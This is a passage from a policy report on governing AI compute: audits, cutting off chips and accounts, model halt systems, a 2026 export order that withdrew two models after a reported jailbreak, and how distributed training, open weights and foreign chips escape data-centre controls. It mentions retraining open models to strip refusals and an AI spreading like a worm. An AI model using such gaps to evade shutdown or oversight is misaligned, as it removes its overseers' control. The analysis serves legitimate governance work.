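European data-protection law extends such a duty to subcontractors. Since 2018, a company that processes personal data for another has had to "allow for and contribute to audits, including inspections". If it hires a subcontractor, it must impose the same data-protection duties on the subcontractor, and it remains liable if the subcontractor fails to meet them. A similar rule for compute would make a neocloud answerable for its resellers and give it a reason to check them.

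The AI Act will impose a narrower requirement from December 2027, when its main rules for high-risk systems start to apply. The maker of such a system will need a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs to comply. It is unclear whether companies that rent out accelerators will count as suppliers.

Export licences can have a similar effect without a general law. When BIS makes a buyer identify its downstream users as a condition of a licence, the buyer has to put that duty into its own contracts. If a reseller then lies, the buyer can sue for breach, and BIS can refuse further licences once it discovers the lie. The threat from BIS is probably stronger, because a lawsuit in another country is slow and a neocloud needs new chips every few years.

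### Independent auditors and rights for outsiders

An independent auditor could examine a company's secret contracts and records and publish only a conclusion. This would protect trade secrets and reduce the conflict of interest, provided the company did not control the audit. Microsoft hired the law firm that investigated its Israeli contract, so the public had to trust both Microsoft and the firm. A regulator could instead choose the auditor, charge the company for the work and require the auditor to report serious breaches directly to the regulator. DORA's detailed rules also let several banks share one audit of a common supplier, and developers or public bodies could split the cost in the same way.

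Contracts can also give rights to people who never signed them. In England, a 1999 law lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract says so, or if the term is meant to benefit that person and nothing in the contract shows that the parties intended otherwise. The EU's standard clauses for sending personal data abroad go further by letting the people whose data is sent enforce most of the terms against both the companies that send it and those that receive it.

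An AI contract could similarly let the people protected by a ban on surveillance ask a court to stop the surveillance. They would still need to learn about the breach, which is difficult when even the developer cannot see what its customer is doing. This right would therefore work best if an auditor also had access to the records. Few companies would offer it to outsiders voluntarily, so a legislature would probably have to require it.

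## Cutting off access to computing power

When a customer breaks the law or its contract, a provider or government can limit the customer's access to computing power without shutting down a whole data centre. The table lists six measures, from the mildest to the most drastic. The speeds are rough and assume that whoever takes the measure is willing to act.

| Measure | Who can do it | How fast | Who else suffers | Can the customer resume elsewhere? |
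|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse new capacity | Provider, chip seller or export authority | At once | Nobody directly | Yes, if another provider has free chips |
| Lower a quota | Provider | Minutes, but only for new requests | Other teams in the same company | Yes, on the same condition |
| Stop one job | Developer, or a provider that can identify the job | Seconds to minutes | People using that job's results | Yes, from the last saved copy |
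| Suspend an account | Provider | Minutes | The customer's other projects and its own users | Yes, with a copy outside the account |
| Disconnect a site | Site operator or network companies | Minutes to hours | Every tenant and its users | Yes, with a copy outside the site |
| Remove a site's power | Site operator or utility | Seconds to days | Every tenant, and possibly the grid | Yes, with a copy outside the site |

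A provider can refuse a customer new capacity without interrupting work already running, so this measure suits a customer that has not yet answered the provider's questions. Heim and colleagues suggest it for developers that lack a required licence. Lowering a customer's quota also leaves existing machines running, but it may gradually reduce the number available to a large training run, because hardware fails every few hours in runs on 16,000 chips and the customer might be unable to get replacements.

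Stopping one job costs little if the developer saves its progress often. If the run on 16,000 H100s saves a copy every hour, a sudden stop wastes at most 16,000 accelerator-hours, or about $44,000 at $2.74 each. Suspending the whole account can do far more damage, because the same account may also run the developer's chatbot.

Disconnecting a site from the network cuts off its users, but a training run inside the building can continue. Cutting the power stops everything, but a utility can't do this alone because the site's backup generators start when the grid supply fails, and they can often run for a day or more on stored fuel. A sudden loss of demand can also disturb the grid. In July 2024, data centres in Northern Virginia drawing about 1,500 megawatts switched to backup power after a transmission fault, and grid operators had to bring the voltage back down.

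### Stopping an account and stopping a model

A provider can quickly find and stop everything a customer is running, because its records link each server to an account. It normally has no record of which models are running on those servers. One account may contain dozens of models, and copies of one model may run in many accounts at several providers. Heim and colleagues want providers to be able to disable a dangerous system, such as an AI that spreads like a computer worm. But a provider that cannot read its customers' code or data may have to stop many harmless jobs to be sure of stopping the dangerous one.

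The developer knows which model runs where. So does a cloud company that hosts models itself and sells access to them, like the platform in the Nixon trace. Either can withdraw one model and leave the rest running.

Cutting off a developer's computing power does not destroy its model. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that anyone with the model's parameters, also called weights, and enough computing power can run another copy. A trillion weights take up about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Resuming training also requires records from the training software, which make the saved copy several times larger but still easy to store. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of its weights once it has published them. Suspending the developer's account then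 has no effect on copies that other people have downloaded.

However, the copy is useless without chips. A developer that lost 16,000 accelerators in 2026 could have waited months for another cluster of that size, and might have had to rewrite its software for a different kind of chip. If its only saved copy was in the suspended account, the developer would also have needed the provider's permission to retrieve it. A cut-off therefore delays a large training run much more than it delays someone running a finished model on a few servers.

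### OpenAI's 35-second halt

Developers can stop their own models fastest. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, explains how the company contains and monitors models from training to release. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that stops them. The system tracks all inference OpenAI runs for research, including the answers models generate during training and testing, and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, the models' output stops too.

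The 35 seconds begin when OpenAI decides to act, so they do not include the time it takes to notice a problem. A thousand AI agents, each producing 50 tokens a second, could produce 1.75 million tokens before the halt took effect. The 35-second figure also doesn't apply to the stage of training in which a model only reads text, since there is no output to stop. The decision to halt is OpenAI's, so a regulator that wanted the same speed would need the legal power to give the order and someone at the company ready to carry it out.

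### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most powerful models. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Rozenshtein reports that this took hours, while Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) dates the withdrawal to a day after the order.

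The dispute concerned a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown how to use Fable for a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and provides it with computing power. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Anthropic's objection to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over such a finding.

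The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it let listed "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. It lifted the rest on 30 June, and the models became available again on 1 July.

Anthropic carried out the withdrawal by removing exactly two models within about a day, without anyone switching off a chip. A company renting it servers would have struggled to do the same. However, the order harmed far more people than those it named.

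### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that BIS had sent such letters to Nvidia about chips for China. Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it covered foreigners everywhere.

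Commerce's stated grounds did not fit the dispute well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce relied on a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, although the order covered people of every foreign nationality. Commerce also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology. According to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not mention cybersecurity.

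American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a model's weights probably counts as a release, but an ordinary user receives only the model's answers. This distinction fits earlier advice on cloud computing from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which added in 2016 that potential access to technology alone was not a release.

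One possible reply for Commerce was that access might eventually reveal what the model can do, because rivals can train their own models on large numbers of its answers, a process called distillation. But according to Harvard Law Review, export rules exempt the release of compiled software to foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled programmer can work backwards from it to the original code. Rozenshtein raises a second possible reply, that an answer explaining how to build a cyberweapon could itself be controlled technology. That would support blocking dangerous answers, but the letter restricted the models as a whole. On these arguments, Commerce had a plausible case for controlling the weights but a weak one for cutting off ordinary users.

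A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted it a week later, so the court had little time to test the government's reasoning.

### Criticism of the order

Much of the criticism concerned procedure. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, a law firm's commentary, points out that the letter ending the dispute gave no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic's business customers had no say in either decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result an arbitrary licensing system that applies only after a model is released. Rozenshtein adds that the order could have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

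The effects spread beyond Anthropic. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want this to become the long-term default. A company that has seen its rival lose two products overnight has good reason to agree to an informal request. If it agrees, there is no order for it to challenge in court.

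An executive order issued shortly before the withdrawal had ruled out mandatory licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that licensing now exists anyway, through the export controls and a "voluntary" framework that officials reportedly completed in August but did not publish. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

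### Proposals for wider powers

Days before the June order, Anthropic's own chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to stop unsafe models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed that outside experts test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. If the experts found unacceptable risks, the government could block the model's release. He wanted the power limited to those dangers and protected against political favouritism.

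In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further, outlining legislation that would let the government block risky training as well as release. The legislation would also impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. Evaluators working inside the company with employee-like access would help officials learn of a dangerous training run before it finished.

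Amodei rejects a general pause, arguing that it is infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

Another federal bill would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to shut down models that are out of control and pose a serious threat. CPO Magazine reports that a developer that failed to comply could be liable for up to $20 million a day. Renting the 16,000 H100s costs about $1.05 million a day, so the maximum penalty would be roughly 19 times the rental cost.

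*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most far-reaching plan, a "Compute Pause Button". It would stop training above a set amount of compute worldwide, so that a developer could not avoid the limit by moving to another provider. Governments would cap chip production and license exports, and a global registry would track where chips went. The chips themselves would enforce a ceiling on operations, or stop working without a current licence.

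Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible initial ceiling for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a cluster. The 16,000-chip run used 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and would exceed the training ceiling, although its cluster has less than a sixth of the speed allowed. Grok 4's training run used about 50 times the training ceiling, so a rule at this level would forbid training runs of a size companies already carry out. The ceiling would also need regular revision, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel could lower it when tests show this happening.

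They acknowledge that some of the mechanisms are not ready and that they are not assuming governments will agree. The accelerators already in use have no such controls. A worldwide switch would also be dangerous, because anyone who stole the licensing keys or gained control of the body that issued them could stop many countries' computers at once.

### Misuse by governments and companies

The June order shows how hard it can be to tell a safety measure from a political one. It came amid the dispute over military use of Claude, in which a judge later found that the government had acted unlawfully. Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But Amazon reportedly demonstrated a jailbreak, and Sacks says officials asked for a fix before they used export controls. If Commerce had published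 a standard in advance and applied it to every developer, outsiders could at least have checked whether Anthropic's models met it.

Foreign customers have a further reason to worry, because a government they did not elect can withdraw a service they rely on. Chatham House notes that the June ban cut off cyber defenders in partner countries. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that the ban gave others a reason not to build their future on American AI. Losing a cloud account is more dangerous than losing access to one model, because the account may also hold a hospital's records or a ministry's email.

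A compute provider could abuse its position by cutting off a competitor or critic and calling it a security measure. Amazon's reported part in the June dispute shows how much influence a provider can have even without interfering with its customer's servers. Amazon had the skill to test Anthropic's model, access to the White House and a large investment in Anthropic. That investment gave it a reason not to harm Anthropic, but a provider with no such investment might have less reason for restraint.

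### Safeguards from frozen bank accounts

Banks and courts have long stopped people from using things they depend on. In England, an investigator who wants to freeze a bank account under the Proceeds of Crime Act must normally convince a magistrates' court that there are reasonable grounds to suspect the money comes from crime or is meant for use in it. The table compares such a freeze with a suspension under AWS's standard terms and with the June order.

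| Safeguard | English account freeze | AWS suspension | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated grounds | Suspected link to crime | Grounds listed in the contract | Military-intelligence risk |
| Notice | Yes, unless it would defeat the purpose | Given when the suspension begins | No advance notice |
| Evidence | A court considers it first | AWS decides for itself | No independent review first |
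| Time limit | Normally two years at most | None | None |
| Appeal | Anyone affected can ask the court to change or end the freeze | A claim under the contract | A lawsuit |
| Compensation | Possible in exceptional cases | Usually capped at a year's fees | None provided |

Cloud customers therefore have some of these safeguards, mostly in weak forms. The most important missing safeguard is an independent decision before the cut-off or soon after it. Customers in the European Union have slightly more protection because the Digital Services Act requires hosting companies, including cloud companies, to give reasons when they suspend a customer over illegal content or content that breaches their terms. This duty does not cover every official order, and it might not cover disputes about how much compute a customer used.

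American customers can sue the government, but Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the statute people usually use to challenge federal agencies. Customers have to argue instead that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing of weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. The Supreme Court set a useful precedent in 1965 by requiring film censors to decide quickly, go to court themselves and bear the burden of proof.

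Some asset freezes lack good safeguards. The US Treasury can freeze assets under sanctions law without asking a court first, and a listing can last indefinitely. European sanctions once had weak safeguards too. In 2008 the EU's highest court ruled for Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen without telling him the evidence or hearing his side.

A law on cutting off compute would need shorter deadlines than a law on freezing money, because a model that has waited two years to finish training may be worthless, while frozen money would still be in the account. The law could let a regulator order an emergency stop for a few days, then require it to justify the stop to a judge. English courts can release frozen money for living expenses or to keep a business going. A judge could similarly let a suspended developer keep its medical customers online, or make the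 provider preserve a half-trained model without allowing anyone to run it.

Compensation is harder to design. At $2.74 an hour per chip, a wrongful ten-day shutdown would cost the developer in the example about $10.5 million in rent alone, and it might lose much more if a rival released its model first. Full compensation could make officials too cautious in a real emergency. Paying at least the wasted rent would give them a reason to check the evidence without making every mistake ruinously expensive. If a provider is immune from liability when it obeys an official order, as in British financial regulation, the customer bears the loss unless the state pays.

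## When controlling data centres does not control AI

A provider or government can cut off only the computing power it knows about. Five developments let people train or run capable AI on hardware that officials can't identify, or on too little hardware to attract attention: training over the internet, more efficient methods, improvements made after training, models that anyone can download, and chips from suppliers outside American control.

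### Training over ordinary internet links

In some newer training methods, each participant trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing a compressed summary of the changes, rather than exchanging corrections after every step. An ordinary internet connection can carry these summaries, so participants can work from different buildings or countries and use different providers.

The largest documented run of this kind trained a model of 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, explain that anyone could join or leave, although each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. It did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. The rule of six gives the run's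 total compute:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

That is about a fifth of the Marin run, a twentieth of the European Union's threshold and a thousandth of Grok 4's training run.

Parameter counts can make this gap look smaller than it is. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes a model trained over the internet with 100 billion parameters, more than Covenant-72B. But the two-day training run covered only 1.1 billion tokens, so it used about 700 times less compute than Covenant-72B's. Cruz presents the run as a test of whether the system works, and training ran at about 65% of the speed of similar chips in one data centre.

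Runs like these may also be hard to stop. *Agora* (2026) reports that the training of Pluralis-8B, a smaller model, recovered without intervention after many contributors left at the same time. An authority that shut down some contributors might only slow such a run.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the compute of the largest internet-trained runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, internet-trained runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, mainly because small projects would struggle to gather enough hardware. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is 4% of the compute used to train Grok 4. Adding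 participants also makes learning less efficient, and going from one to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a third.

The leading companies have little reason to accept these losses when they can afford large data centres. When they join distant sites, as Microsoft has with Fairwater, each site is still big enough to find. Dispersed training is a greater problem for rules with low limits. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses simulations to argue that dispersed hardware could exceed the lowest proposed treaty limits cheaply, but that the cost rises steeply towards the frontier. The simulations extrapolate well beyond any run so far. Rahman recommends chip registers and whistleblower programmes, because a dispersed run needs more chips in total than a concentrated one and somebody has to supply them.

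### The same ability from less compute

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to train a model with a given ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the amount falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more.

Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three that are close together: a halving every eight months (a factor of 2.8 a year), a guess of about 4 a year by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and about 3 a year from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which measures something slightly different, the cost of running models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its much higher figure on subjective weights for different levels of ability.

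Suppose that at the end of 2026, training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁵ FLOP. The table shows how much compute it would take to train a model with the same ability later.

| End of year | If the need falls threefold a year | If it falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2027 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 2028 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| 2029 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 10²² |

Even at the slower rate, by the end of 2029 training the model would take less compute than training Covenant-72B did. Training it on the 758 H100s that a Chinese company can rent at a foreign site without a licence would take over a year now, but only about two weeks by the end of 2029. A threshold still set at 10²⁵ would no longer cover the model.

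The European Commission can change the threshold, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the AI Act has no formula for doing so automatically. The paper cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10²⁶. Raising it makes sense if the purpose is to single out the leading developers, whose training runs keep growing. But to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall, and each reduction would bring in more universities and small companies.

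Efficiency may help small developers less than the table suggests. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* separates methods that work at any scale from those whose benefit depends on having a lot of compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses the thesis that a few scale-dependent methods account for most of the measured progress. In its hypothetical example, a method doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP but multiplies it by 1,000 at 10²⁵. If most progress is like that, the developers with the largest clusters get most of the benefit. They can also use any method that a small developer can, with far more compute.

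### Gains made after training

A limit on training compute works best if training largely determines what a model can do. But a finished model can often do more if it reasons for longer, makes many attempts and picks the best, or runs inside a "scaffold", software that gives it tools and memory. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) points out that the American and European compute thresholds do not account for inference, the computation a model does when answering. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model does more inference.

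*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports several examples. A Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, by combining many of its own attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Google's Big Sleep, which connected a language model to a debugger and other tools, found a previously unknown software vulnerability, and outside groups have since built systems that look for vulnerabilities automatically.

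These gains are hard to detect from a data centre because separate attempts need no fast links between them. A thousand attempts at the average request in the Nixon trace, on a model of Marin's size, would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly a ten-millionth of the compute used to train Marin. A provider that examined only its 200 largest jobs would miss these attempts.

Some later stages of training can also be divided among dispersed machines. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, so much of the computing is inference. The developers of INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines on a dispersed network for this stage, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes both reinforcement learning and generating artificial training data as easier to divide than the main stage of training.

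Still, extra inference can make up for a weaker model only within limits, and the most elaborate scaffolds may help strong models more than weak ones. Goemans and colleagues therefore want to keep oversight of models and add oversight of companies, AI agents and cloud use. Ansari examined 20 mechanisms for overseeing inference and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use, but they work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill. Ansari rated none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs models itself.

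### Open models on private machines

Anyone can run a model whose developer has published its weights. Zhang (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced*, reports that DeepSeek released two such models in April, with 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters. *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a guide from the open-source model-serving project vLLM, cites users who ran versions of the smaller model on eight or even four H100 GPUs.

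Four H100s are about half a percent of the November export rule's limit and would cost around $8,000 a month to rent at $2.74 an hour each. A group that bought the server instead could keep it in an office, with no cloud bill or identity check, and it would use too little power to stand out. The group could also retrain the model to remove its built-in refusals, and no developer or provider would be monitoring the requests.

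Control over data centres can still matter before an open model is published, because its developer must first train it, usually on a large cluster. A government that could delay a release would have one chance to do so. After that, its remaining advantage is the time between the first closed model with a dangerous ability and the first open model with the same ability. Goemans and colleagues warn that extra inference shortens this interval, and the DeepSeek-V3.2 results suggest that it may already be very short on some tasks.

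### Chips from other suppliers

American export rules apply most strongly to chips that contain American technology. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and said that Ascend 950 hardware was already handling substantial traffic from its users. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that, over two hours of this traffic, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, after which each answer arrived at about 138 tokens a second. The wait was short partly because most of the input was already in the cache.

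This is good evidence that a leading Chinese developer can serve users at commercial speed without American chips, though the figures don't show how many Ascend chips it used. Other developers may find it easier to do the same, because DeepSeek says it released the software to help more teams use domestic hardware (Chu, 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*). DeepSeek had already worked with Huawei on programming tools for the chips, AsiaOne reported in September (*DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools*, 2026). Shan and Patel (2026, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027.

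Training is harder to move. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reported in June that Huawei chips had been used to refine an existing DeepSeek model, but that Chinese chipmakers were struggling with training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes such difficulties to unstable and poorly documented software. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, and to face higher costs when they can't get them.

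Huawei also makes far less computing capacity than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2026 will be under 4% of Nvidia's, mainly because Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. It expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the figure at 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, on assumptions about Huawei's production that it calls very aggressive.

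A small share of a very large total can still exceed a legal threshold. If the Horinger site's 81,000 H100-equivalents ran at 40% utilisation, which may be generous for Huawei's software, they would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about four days and Grok 4's training total in six months. China's shortage of chips does less to prevent any single project of this size than to limit how many it can run at once and how soon it can match the next generation of American models.

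Privately owned clusters are another gap, because their owners need no cloud account. When a developer uses someone else's chips, the person paying may not be the user. Open Athena is training the Marin model with compute donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife. That run is public, but a secretive recipient of a similar gift might leave little trace in billing records. A register that tracked chips from the factory would cover private owners of Nvidia hardware, except those with diverted chips. It would cover Huawei's chips only if China agreed to take part.

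### What large sites still control

The best reply to these arguments is that the most capable systems still need enormous amounts of compute. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure from July to September 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That would rent about 1.6 million H100s for the quarter at $2.74 an hour each. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year, even though it has access to the same efficient methods as smaller developers. Nobody can hide a cluster of that size or assemble it from spare machines.

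Wide deployment needs large sites too. One server may be enough for a few people writing malware, but a company that serves hundreds of millions of users or runs huge numbers of AI agents needs data centres, power contracts and chip suppliers. A government that wanted to limit the effect of AI on employment, or stop a dangerous product from reaching the public, would still have companies to inspect and sites to restrict.

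Delay is also useful. Grok 4's training run used about 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B's. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a run of Covenant's size could produce a model as capable as Grok 4 after a little over six years. If it falls tenfold a year, that would take three years. If training runs conducted over the internet also kept growing twentyfold a year, they could match Grok 4 in under two years even at the slower rate, although the leading models would have improved by then.

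Software companies could use such a delay to fix vulnerabilities, and health agencies could use it to prepare for new pathogens. Rahman notes that slower progress would give researchers more time to make models safe. The delay is wasted if nobody does this work, and it burdens people with legitimate uses for the chips. But a control that small groups will eventually escape can still be worthwhile if it gives everyone else several years to prepare.

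### Different aims need different coverage

To track the leading developers, a government needs information about a few companies and perhaps a few dozen large sites. Missing a thousand small servers would hardly matter. The five developments interfere less with this aim than with the others, at least for American companies. Chinese developers will become harder to follow as they move to domestic chips.

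Controls meant to prevent misuse by a small group would have to cover almost every server, because the group may need only one. No method described so far covers nearly that many. Large cloud companies and model developers can refuse or report some dangerous uses, but a group with its own server and an open model does not need their services.

How widely a treaty must monitor depends on the limit it sets on training compute. A ban on training runs larger than Grok 4's would mostly involve sites that satellites can find. In 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed a much lower limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Covenant-72B, a public project that anyone with the hardware could join, used about half that amount. Governments might also help to conceal violations from inspectors. On-chip meters could help to expose violations, but no working prototype exists.

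| Development | Aim it damages most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training over the internet | Verifying a treaty, especially one with a low limit | A violator could avoid the large sites that inspectors know how to find |
| More efficient methods | Preventing misuse by a small group | Each year more groups can afford to train a model with a given dangerous ability |
| Gains made after training | Preventing misuse by a small group | Small, separate workloads can add abilities that no training threshold counts |
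| Open models | Preventing misuse by a small group | The group needs no large training run, cloud account or permission |
| Independent chips and private clusters | Verifying a treaty | A state could keep undeclared chips that no foreign supplier has recorded |
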